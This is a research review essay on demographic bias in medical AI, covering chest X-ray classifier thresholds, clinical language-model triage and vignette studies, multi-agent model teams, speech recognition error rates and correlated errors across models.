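A gap in AUC means the model distinguishes sick from healthy patients less well in one group, and only a better model can fix that. When AUC is equal but error rates differ, the gap comes from applying one cut-off to groups whose scores differ. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of gap in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings and embeddings from nine public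 base models.

Within each hospital, none of the 117 classifiers showed a statistically significant race gap in AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, however, 107 had a significant race gap in false positives. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, 54 classifiers had such a gap, and the median difference was 6.

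Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median classifier raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. But it also missed more findings in Hispanic patients, detecting only 50%, compared with 70% in White patients. The same cut-off was stricter for Hispanic patients, so their lower false-alarm rate didn't mean better care.

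The part of the study most informative about inherited bias compares base models pretrained in different ways, along with a network that had random weights and no pretraining.

| Base model | Median race gap in false positive rate, within hospitals |
|---|---|
| Nine public models | 0.092 |
| Pretrained on the X-rays as they came | 0.089 |
| Pretrained on equal numbers from each race group | 0.096 |
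| Pretrained with demographic terms deleted from reports | 0.092 |
| Pretrained with race, sex and age added to reports | 0.102 |
| Random weights | 0.093 |

A network that started from random weights can't have inherited a bias from pretraining data, yet its gap was as large as the others'. In these two hospitals, then, the local images and labels and the shared cut-off produce a gap of this size without any pretraining. A hospital that finds such a gap can't assume that a different base model would remove it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at the cut-off first, though they didn't test whether separate cut-offs help.

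The study doesn't show that AUC is equal across racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical test would have detected only a race gap of 0.082 or more, and the median gap was 0.060. The study does show that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046 in these data, because the difference between the best and worst of several groups is always above zero. Kim and colleagues report an average race gap in AUC of 0.069 from the same hospital, so a good part of that gap may be noise.

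Two common shortcuts, pooling hospitals and treating every image as independent, make such errors more likely. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all hospitals, the race gap in AUC became significant in 40 of the 117 classifiers, because the race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. When they shuffled race at random among patients, they still got a significant gap in false positives 52% of the time with a test that treated every image as independent, compared with the expected 5% with a test that counted patients.

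### Does medical pretraining widen the gaps?

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, compared six foundation models, three pretrained on medical images and three on everyday photographs. Unlike Glocker and colleagues, they fine-tuned all the weights on CheXpert. The medical models were more accurate but had larger gaps between groups. All six did worse for women than for men.

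Combining the three medical models gave an AUC of 81.6 out of 100, with gaps of 1.39 points between the sexes and 3.12 between races. The three models trained on photographs reached 80.4, with gaps of 0.78 and 2.94. The racial gaps differed by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to guide a purchase, but the difference in the sex gaps was clearer, at 0.61 points. More medical pretraining reduced the gaps. For example, when the researchers pretrained one model for 800 rounds instead of 200, its racial gap fell from 3.56 to 3.03 points.

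Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Models pretrained on photographs were still fairer in most cases, and the researchers attribute the remaining gaps primarily to pretraining. That inference is too strong, because inconsistent labels and hard-to-read images can produce gaps even when the fine-tuning data are balanced.

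A 2025 conference abstract by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, points to the opposite conclusion. It measured how often models labelled abnormal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR as normal. The rates for Black and White patients differed by 7.1 percentage points with an ordinary supervised model, 8.5 with RAD-DINO and 6.6 with Google's chest X-ray model, which belongs to the line that Glocker and colleagues had criticised. The medical models' gaps were similar to or sometimes smaller than those of DINOv2, which was trained on general images.

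The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in hospital, measure and form of adaptation. Khan and colleagues measured ranking over 14 findings after full fine-tuning, while Khosravi and colleagues measured errors at a cut-off on a single label with frozen embeddings. Together, the studies give no general reason to prefer either kind of pretraining on fairness grounds.

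Khosravi and colleagues also used a language model, instead of the usual rule-based program, to extract labels from radiologists' reports. With the new labels, the racial gap shrank by 18% to 24% in the three models above, and the age gap by 35% to 46%. Some of what looks like bias in a model can therefore be bias in the labels. New labels may change both what a classifier learns and how researchers count its errors, so either could explain the improvement.

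*Demographic Bias in Misdiagnosis by Computational Pathology Models* (Vaidya and colleagues, 2024) found that richer features from foundation models narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in reading tissue slides, but didn't close them. A stronger base model therefore seems able to reduce gaps caused by weaker features, which fits the idea that models perform worse for some groups when an embedding leaves out detail.

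The broadest comparison suggests that disparities depend more on the data than on the model. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 foundation models on classifying medical images and outlining structures in them. The disparities on a given dataset were consistent across models, and existing methods for reducing unfairness had limited effect. A vendor's evidence of fairness on one dataset is therefore of limited use to a hospital with different patients, even if the base model is the same.

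### Models compared with radiologists

Comparing a model with clinicians can show whether its gaps between patient groups are larger than those in the care it would replace. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was trained by matching X-rays with reports, without disease labels, and can be used to look for a condition described in words. Its overall accuracy on three findings was comparable to the radiologists' or better, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938. But on all three, the share of disease missed differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists, especially between White men and Black women.

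The sample is small for such comparisons. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, so if the test set is similar, it has only about 36, and only those with the disease count towards underdiagnosis. The published p-values, as low as $10^{-206}$, presumably come from comparing computer-generated resamples of the data, and greatly overstate the certainty. The model also needed a fixed cut-off, while the radiologists made their usual judgements, so the study doesn't show whether the model was worse at detecting disease in some groups or the cut-off was wrong for them.

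Yang and colleagues also tested the model on MIMIC-CXR, a much larger dataset of 357,167 images. The model more often called abnormal X-rays normal if the patient was female, Black or aged 18 to 40. These groups also had fewer false alarms, which again suggests that a shared cut-off was too strict for some of them. The study didn't have radiologists' readings for these images, so the evidence that models are less fair than doctors comes from the smaller datasets.

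### Underdiagnosis in younger patients

Gaps between age groups are usually larger than gaps by race or sex. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested three models on 1.3 million X-rays and found that the rate of missed abnormalities differed by up to 28 percentage points between age groups. A stronger classifier on the same embeddings raised RAD-DINO's AUC from about 0.83 to 0.95, but disparities persisted in all three models.

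*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models on a Multimodal Structured Clinical Benchmark* (2026) tested three frozen base models, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, on INSPECT, a dataset of CT scans and health records for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Classifiers built on these models missed 63% to 80% of embolisms in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90. A companion analysis, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (2026), reports the same figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports that including health records improved AUC for diagnosis by at most 0.003.

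Disease prevalence is an obvious possible explanation. If embolism is rarer among younger patients in the data, a classifier that can tell age from the scan will give them lower scores, and fewer will pass a shared cut-off. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Assume that the evidence in the scan follows a bell curve in sick and in healthy patients, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart, and that it is equally clear at all ages. Let $p$ be the prevalence and $m$ the share of disease missed. If the classifier has learned the prevalence at each age correctly, then

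$$\Phi^{-1}(m_{\text{young}}) - \Phi^{-1}(m_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{young}})}{d}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. The overall AUC in the audit was about 0.68, which corresponds to $d = 0.66$. At the middle of each range, $m$ is about 0.715 in younger patients and 0.36 in older patients. The left side is then 0.93, so the difference in log-odds only has to be $0.66 \times 0.93 = 0.61$. This makes the odds about 1.8 times as high in older patients, for example a prevalence of 20% against 12%.

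An ordinary difference in prevalence could therefore produce the whole gap, because $d$ is small. When a model gets little information from the scan, it relies heavily on how common the disease is. A more accurate model would have a much smaller gap with the same patients.

But this explanation fails for two of the three base models, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. It holds only if the classifier ranks young patients as well as old ones, and with these two models the AUC for younger patients was 0.508, hardly better than guessing. Changing the cut-off would not help, because detecting 64% of embolisms in young patients, as in old ones, would mean flagging about 63% of the young patients who have none. Unless the young group is so small that 0.508 is due to chance, these models' embeddings gave the classifiers almost no information for detecting embolisms in young patients.

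MedImageInsight may be different, because training its classifier to disregard age cut the age gap from 33.3 to 6.9 points and lowered overall AUC by only 0.011. This training can't add information that the frozen embedding lacks, so most of the gap probably came from the classifier giving younger patients lower scores, not from the embedding lacking information about their clots.

Software can detect pulmonary embolisms about as well in younger patients as in older ones. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism Detection* (2026), sensitivity was 87.4% in patients under 40 and 88.0% in those aged 65 and over. The product and patients differ from those in the INSPECT audit, so this result doesn't identify what went wrong there, but it makes biology an unlikely explanation.

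The gaps in chest X-ray models have a similar mixture of causes. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the gap in false positives between age groups within hospitals was significant in 116 of 117 classifiers, and the gap in AUC was significant in 64. Changing the cut-off would often leave a real difference in accuracy between age groups, unlike for race.

### What can these studies attribute to the base model?

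If a gap changes when researchers swap the base model but keep the patients, labels and classifier the same, the base model is a plausible cause. By that test, the base model seems to account for a modest share of the gaps on chest X-rays. In Khosravi and colleagues' comparison, the racial gap was 1.9 points larger with RAD-DINO than with Google's model. Chavoshi and colleagues found a similar spread, with the average disparity in missed abnormalities ranging from 6.7 points with CheXagent to 8.4 with Google's model. Google's model had the smallest gap in the first study and the largest in the second, so the ranking of the models depends on the data and the measure.

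The cause of a gap is harder to identify when all the models share it. The gap may come from the labels, the cut-off or the patients, or from a weakness that all the base models share. Comparison with a network that had no pretraining helps to separate these causes, as it did for race gaps in false positives. Even then, two gaps of the same size can have different causes. Simple classifiers on frozen embeddings may also behave differently from a product that a vendor has fine-tuned.

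Overlap between training and test data can also distort the comparison. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included 114,625 of the 125,992 chest X-rays on which Lotfinia and colleagues tested it. Their main results held when they excluded RAD-DINO and another model with the same problem. But a hospital can't expect a base model to perform as well on the hospital's own images as on images the model was pretrained on.

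The most useful comparison for INSPECT would be with CT-LRCN, the baseline that beat all three foundation models overall, with an AUC of 0.721. If CT-LRCN detects embolisms equally well in young and old patients on the same scans, the foundation models' embeddings are probably the cause. If CT-LRCN also fails in young patients, the cause is more likely the data.

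## What do studies of language and speech models show?

Most studies of language models in medicine test the model directly on written questions or cases, using only a prompt. Their results are therefore better evidence about the base model than those of most imaging studies, where a separately trained classifier could be the source of any bias. Many of the language-model studies are paired-input tests, which change only a detail such as the patient's race, sex or income.

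### Early findings and newer models

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. All four models sometimes repeated discredited ideas about race. Asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended formulas that adjust for race, and justified them with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The kidney formulas appeared whether or not the question mentioned race, but the models gave race-based figures for lung capacity only when the question was about a Black patient. A paired-input test could therefore catch the lung error but miss the kidney error, because the model may recommend the same outdated formula in both versions of the question. Many of the bad answers appeared in only some of the five runs.

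In *Coding Inequity*, a 2023 preprint later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent typical patients with each of 18 conditions. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 49 of the 50 patients were Black women. The disease is more common among women and people of African ancestry, but not nearly to that extent.

The researchers then changed the patient's race and gender in 19 training cases. In seven of them, the change significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for all White patients, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea first.

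Two newer models did no better than GPT-4 at inventing patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both date from early 2025 and work through a problem before answering. Across the 18 conditions, the share of Black patients was a median of 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure comes from the original study, which used slightly different prompts, so the increase is less certain than the lack of improvement.

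DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests a cause. In a sample of 20 cases, it chose patients' demographics on the grounds that a disease was more prevalent in some group, without considering actual numbers. But a higher risk doesn't make a group the majority of patients. If 13% of a population has twice the usual risk, its share of all cases is

$$\frac{0.13 \times 2}{0.13 \times 2 + 0.87} \approx 23\%$$

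A model that always picks the group with the highest risk turns this 23% into 100%. This is a serious fault in a tool that writes teaching cases, but it doesn't by itself show that the model will misdiagnose anyone, so Zack and colleagues tested diagnosis separately.

### Emergency cases with different patient backgrounds

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health.

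The models more often directed patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients. The pattern was consistent across all nine models.

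Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran 500 emergency cases through the later GPT-5 and found no improvement in bias over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same kind of test to a finished product. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and tens of thousands of US physicians use it every day. In 100 emergency cases with 20 different labels, its recommendations on triage, tests and treatment were consistent, but those on mental health screening were not:

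| Description of the patient | Responses recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| No demographic label | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Unhoused | 78–87% |

Some of this difference may be justified, because mental illness is more common among homeless people and a doctor might reasonably screen them more often. It is harder to find a medical reason why the rate for Black transgender women should be twice the rate for transgender patients in general. The results suggest that a product can treat patients equally where clinical guidelines are clear and still treat them differently where it has more discretion. The study didn't test the base model without the literature search, so it can't show which part of the product caused either result.

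The direction of bias varies with the task and the model. In tests by Zack and colleagues, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models and found fewer mental health referrals for some groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that favours a group in one decision will favour it in another.

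### Gender and triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether a patient's gender changes how urgently a model rates the case. They used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of short written cases. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers also ran the test with name, age and gender removed.

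| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Pairs with different ratings after removal | Ratio of pairs with the woman rated less urgent to pairs with the man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

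Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender because all exceed a preset threshold of 5%, but the results after removing name, age and gender cast doubt on this. Without those details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any difference between their ratings is presumably noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the noise was about as large as the supposed effect of gender, or larger. The researchers checked for noise directly by running identical cases twice, but only with Gemini, where just 0.4% of the ratings changed.

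The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because noise should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8%, a net disadvantage for women of 4.4 percentage points. The ratio of these two rates fell to 1.00 when the model couldn't see name, age or gender. The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini showed a weaker bias in the same direction.

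All five models received the same cases and instructions, so the differences in direction must come from the models or the way their providers run them. This is clearer evidence of a base-model effect than most imaging studies provide. But a hospital can't rely on a larger or medically trained model to avoid the problem. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared ten open models on children's triage and found that neither size nor medical training consistently made ratings less sensitive to such details.

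Instructions to ignore demographics also had different effects in different models. They reduced Gemini's bias against women but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the share of pairs with different ratings rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and the ratio of pairs that disadvantaged women to pairs that disadvantaged men fell from 1.11 to 0.80. Women had a net disadvantage of about 0.5 per 100 pairs before the instruction, and men had one of about 4.2 after it. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the triage nurses' original ratings. With that prompt, Gemini rated 93% of patients as needing resuscitation.

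A calibration audit could have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients to whom DeepSeek assigned the same level of urgency, the shares of women and men whom the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A bias that affects a few patients in every hundred barely changes these shares.

### Teams of models

Some newer clinical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from the same Boston hospital and changed only the word for the patient's race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male".

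Each team consisted of five copies of one open model. The copies first rated the case independently, then revised their answers in two rounds after reading some or all of the others' answers. The model then read the five final answers and made the decision. Teams were set up in one of four arrangements: every copy read all the others, each read two neighbours, each read only the one before it in a chain, or all communicated through a central copy. Five models and four arrangements gave 20 team designs, each run three times.

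| Model | Independent ratings that changed with race | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | Final team gap, in urgency levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.039–0.061 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.025–0.042 |

The models generated their answers with some randomness, so some of these changes are again noise. But noise can't explain why most of them were towards more urgent care for the Black version. Subtracting the changes towards less urgent care leaves a net shift in about 2.6% of ratings for Phi-4 and 7.0% for Mistral.

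Discussion didn't remove the shift in any of the 20 designs. Of the 60 runs, 57 favoured the Black version on average, three showed no gap and none favoured the White version. The runs aren't independent, because they all used the same 120 cases, but the agreement across five models from different developers is still striking. Every model had at least one arrangement, though not always the same one, in which the team's gap was at least as large as the gap in its members' first answers.

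In one case, a man of 47 had a fever two days after a medical procedure. The five copies of Qwen3 that were given the White version all rated it level 3. Of the five given the Black version, three rated it level 2, which is more urgent, and two rated it level 3. Those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers, so each team ended in complete agreement, but their ratings were one level apart. Either rating is defensible, so a doctor who saw only one version would have no reason to object.

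Wang and colleagues tried to correct the bias at the final step by telling the model to disregard race or by removing the word from the case text. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps grew. The five answers already contained the bias by that step, and a model that reads five ratings of 2 will tend to choose 2 whether or not it is given the patient's race. Warning every copy of the model about stereotypes from the beginning widened the gap in 17 of the 20 designs.

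Removing race can still be useful, even though late removal failed. When all five copies received the text without race, the gap was zero by construction, and accuracy hardly changed. Race was easy to delete in these cases because it appeared as a single word. Real records also contain indirect clues, and *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines how such clues in patient descriptions can shift triage scores.

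Wang and colleagues' own remedy was to show each copy a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or without a stated race. When all the copies could read each other's answers, the gap was 67% to 94% smaller than in the ordinary teams. However, the two gaps are calculated differently. In the ordinary teams, the gap is the difference between two final decisions. The mixed team made only one final decision per case, using the text without race. Its gap is instead the difference between the answers of the copies that saw the Black and White versions, after they had read each other's answers. Copies that discuss a case tend to converge, so some reduction was likely. In the chain, where most copies never saw each other's answers, the gap grew in three of the five models.

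Asking the models for their reasons didn't expose the bias. In a further test with Qwen3 and Mistral, the final ratings of the two versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race. Some of the 62 differences were probably noise, with no racial reason to report. But most such differences favoured one group, and a reviewer who searches explanations for mentions of race will miss that pattern.

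The effect is small for any one patient. A gap of 0.069 levels, the largest in the table above, is equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 by one level. The models' average error against the hospital's ratings was far larger, roughly 0.7 to 1.0 levels. The study used cases from one hospital and tested only open models that the researchers could run themselves, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in a commercial product.

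### Summaries and choice of words

A language model that only writes text can also affect care, because staff may rely on its summary instead of the full record. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested such summaries for gender bias in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health problems and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure.

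Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary plays down her difficulties could receive less help. Rickman didn't measure whether this happened. Both models summarised the same records, so the comparison shows that the choice of base model matters and that such bias isn't inevitable.

Stigmatising language can do harm even when the facts are right. It casts doubt on patients or blames them, for example by saying that someone "refused" treatment when they had asked for time to think. Young and Matthews cite research at Mount Sinai that linked negative language in psychiatric emergency notes to later disparities in schizophrenia diagnoses. If a model drafts a note, the note's tone can influence every clinician who later reads it.

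There is some evidence that models' tone varies with the patient. The OpenEvidence study examined 193 written explanations and found that their structure and tone differed between groups. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate statements about patients in difficult situations, on matters such as the patients' honesty and understanding of their condition. The ratings varied with the patients' demographics. An audit that records only the final recommendation would miss these differences. A search for demographic terms would also miss them, as the explanations in Wang and colleagues' study show.

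### Speech recognition

For a scribe, unequal performance can begin before any language model reads the conversation. The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain it. They traced the gap to the part of the systems that interprets sound. Today's systems are different, and the interviews weren't medical, so the figures don't describe current AI scribes. Comparing identical phrases is still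 a good way to separate the effect of accent from the effect of content.

A transcript with a low error rate can still contain dangerous mistakes, because the measure counts every word equally. Omitting "um" raises the error rate as much as omitting "no" from "no chest pain". In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of recordings. It did this more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the researchers linked the problem to the long pauses in their speech.

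WhisperX, which Alberta's scribe uses, is built on Whisper but first cuts out stretches without speech. That should reduce this failure, and it shows how an adaptation can correct a weakness in the base model. To check whether it does, a hospital would have to compare transcripts with recordings of patients who pause a lot. It would need to make the same comparison for patients with different accents and dialects, and for those who speak languages other than English.

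### Do tests on written cases predict harm?

The main objection to these studies is that they use short written cases instead of real patients. Young and Matthews concede that their cases leave out much of what a triage nurse uses, such as how ill the patient looks, whether they can walk and what the ambulance crew reports. A real product may also work from longer records, and a nurse can overrule its recommendations. None of these studies measured what happened to patients after a biased recommendation.

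These are good reasons not to treat the share of changed answers as a rate of harm. Bias could be greater or smaller in real encounters than in written cases, because more clinical detail might give the model more cues to a patient's background or less reason to rely on a demographic label. Young and Matthews's conclusion that bias in written cases is a lower bound therefore doesn't follow.

The objection is weaker against the claim that these models treat similar cases unequally. This is hard to show from records of actual care, because women and men with chest pain differ in many other ways, any of which could explain a gap in their ratings. A paired-input test holds everything else constant. Triage records also routinely include age and sex, so changing "male" to "female" produces a case the product could well receive. Inserting a patient's race into the first sentence is more artificial,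 at least in hospitals that record race in a separate field.

Human oversight offers limited protection against this kind of bias. A nurse can catch a rating that is plainly wrong, but has little reason to overrule one that is a level lower than the same patient would have received as a man. If nurses followed the model in half of the cases where its suggestion would change their decision, DeepSeek's net disadvantage of 4.4 per 100 pairs would affect about 2.2 women in every 100. This figure is only illustrative, because Young and Matthews chose their cases to cover all levels of urgency and types of complaint, not to match an ordinary day's patients.

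### When more care is unfair

Wang and colleagues found a shift towards more urgent care for Black patients. Young and Matthews cite a study of matched cases in which Black patients received less urgent triage ratings than White patients and waited longer, so the shift may look harmless, or even desirable as a way to compensate.

But triage decides who goes first, so moving one patient up the queue makes others wait. Most of the models in Wang and colleagues' study rated urgency below the hospital's rating more often than above it. Llama's teams rated it lower in 53% of their decisions and higher in 12%. When such a model rates the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the White version, the higher rating may often be closer to the right answer, and the unfairness is that an equally sick White patient remains too far down the list.

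Extra care can also harm patients. Unnecessary scans and admissions carry risks and costs. An unneeded mental health assessment can delay treatment for the actual complaint, and a record of it may affect how later clinicians see the patient. A homeless patient with chest pain, for example, may not benefit from an automatic recommendation for screening.

The shift is also an unreliable way to compensate for past discrimination, because it depends on a word in the record, not on whether a nurse has underestimated the patient. Nobody chose its size, and it varied between models and team designs, so a vendor could change it by accident in the next update. A hospital that wants to correct unequal triage would do better to find which of its own ratings are too low and change those.

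## What changes when many hospitals use the same model or platform?

A second opinion protects patients when the two readers make different mistakes. If two products are built on the same foundation model, the second is more likely to misjudge a patient whom the first misjudged, even if the products have different names and vendors.

### How much does a second opinion add?

Suppose two products each miss 10% of patients with a disease. A hospital runs both, so it misses a patient only if both products do. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same patients, both miss 10% and the second product adds nothing. The cases in between follow from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to language models that check each other's work. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a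 correlation $\rho$ between the errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both rates at 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

| Correlation of errors | Patients whom both products miss | Share of the first product's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Shared errors can also widen a fairness gap. Suppose each of two products misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 20% in group B. If their errors are independent within each group, the two together miss only 1% and 4%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. But if the base model's embeddings leave out detail for group B, the products may well fail on the same patients there. With a correlation of 0.5 in group B and none in group A, the two together miss 12% in group B and 1% in group A. The gap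 is then 11 points, slightly wider than with one product, because adding the second product cuts the miss rate by 9 points in group A but only 8 in group B, where more patients were being missed.

### Monoculture and repeated failure

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse even in normal conditions. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change.

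In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. Under conditions that some common models of ranking meet, that firm gains more from its own recruiter's independent ranking than from a small increase in accuracy. For some levels of algorithm accuracy, each firm then does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

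The theorem doesn't apply directly to hospitals, because they don't compete for patients like this and a correct diagnosis at one takes nothing away from another. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss for one kind of market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But the same few people could still lose every time, even when the overall result is good.

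Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured that kind of repeated failure. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{every system fails the person})}{\prod_i P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

In the example of two products that each miss 10%, $H$ is 1 when their errors are independent, 5.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10 when the errors coincide.

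The researchers trained models for several tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from US census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. When the researchers calculated the measure for racial groups instead of individuals, it stayed near 1. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore overlook people whom every system fails.

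Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on CLIP. For both images and text, models that added only a new final classifier to a foundation model had more failures in common than fully fine-tuned ones. None of these tasks was clinical, but the result is a reason for caution about imaging products that keep the base model frozen.

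### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

AI products from different vendors may still tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

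These figures don't give the $\rho$ in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models with nothing in common could also agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting. The reason hardly matters to a patient, since the second opinion fails either way, but it matters to a hospital that hopes to solve the problem by switching base models.

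Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested this in medicine with 200 written radiology questions. They formed four teams of three models and took each team's majority vote. On average, the teams did no better than their best member. All three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. Three independent models with the average error rate of the study's 34 models, 26.5%, would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer on even fewer. Giving every model the same retrieved reference material didn't help, and all three members then chose the same wrong answer on 6.5% of questions.

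A majority vote among models can miss the right answer even when at least one of them gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

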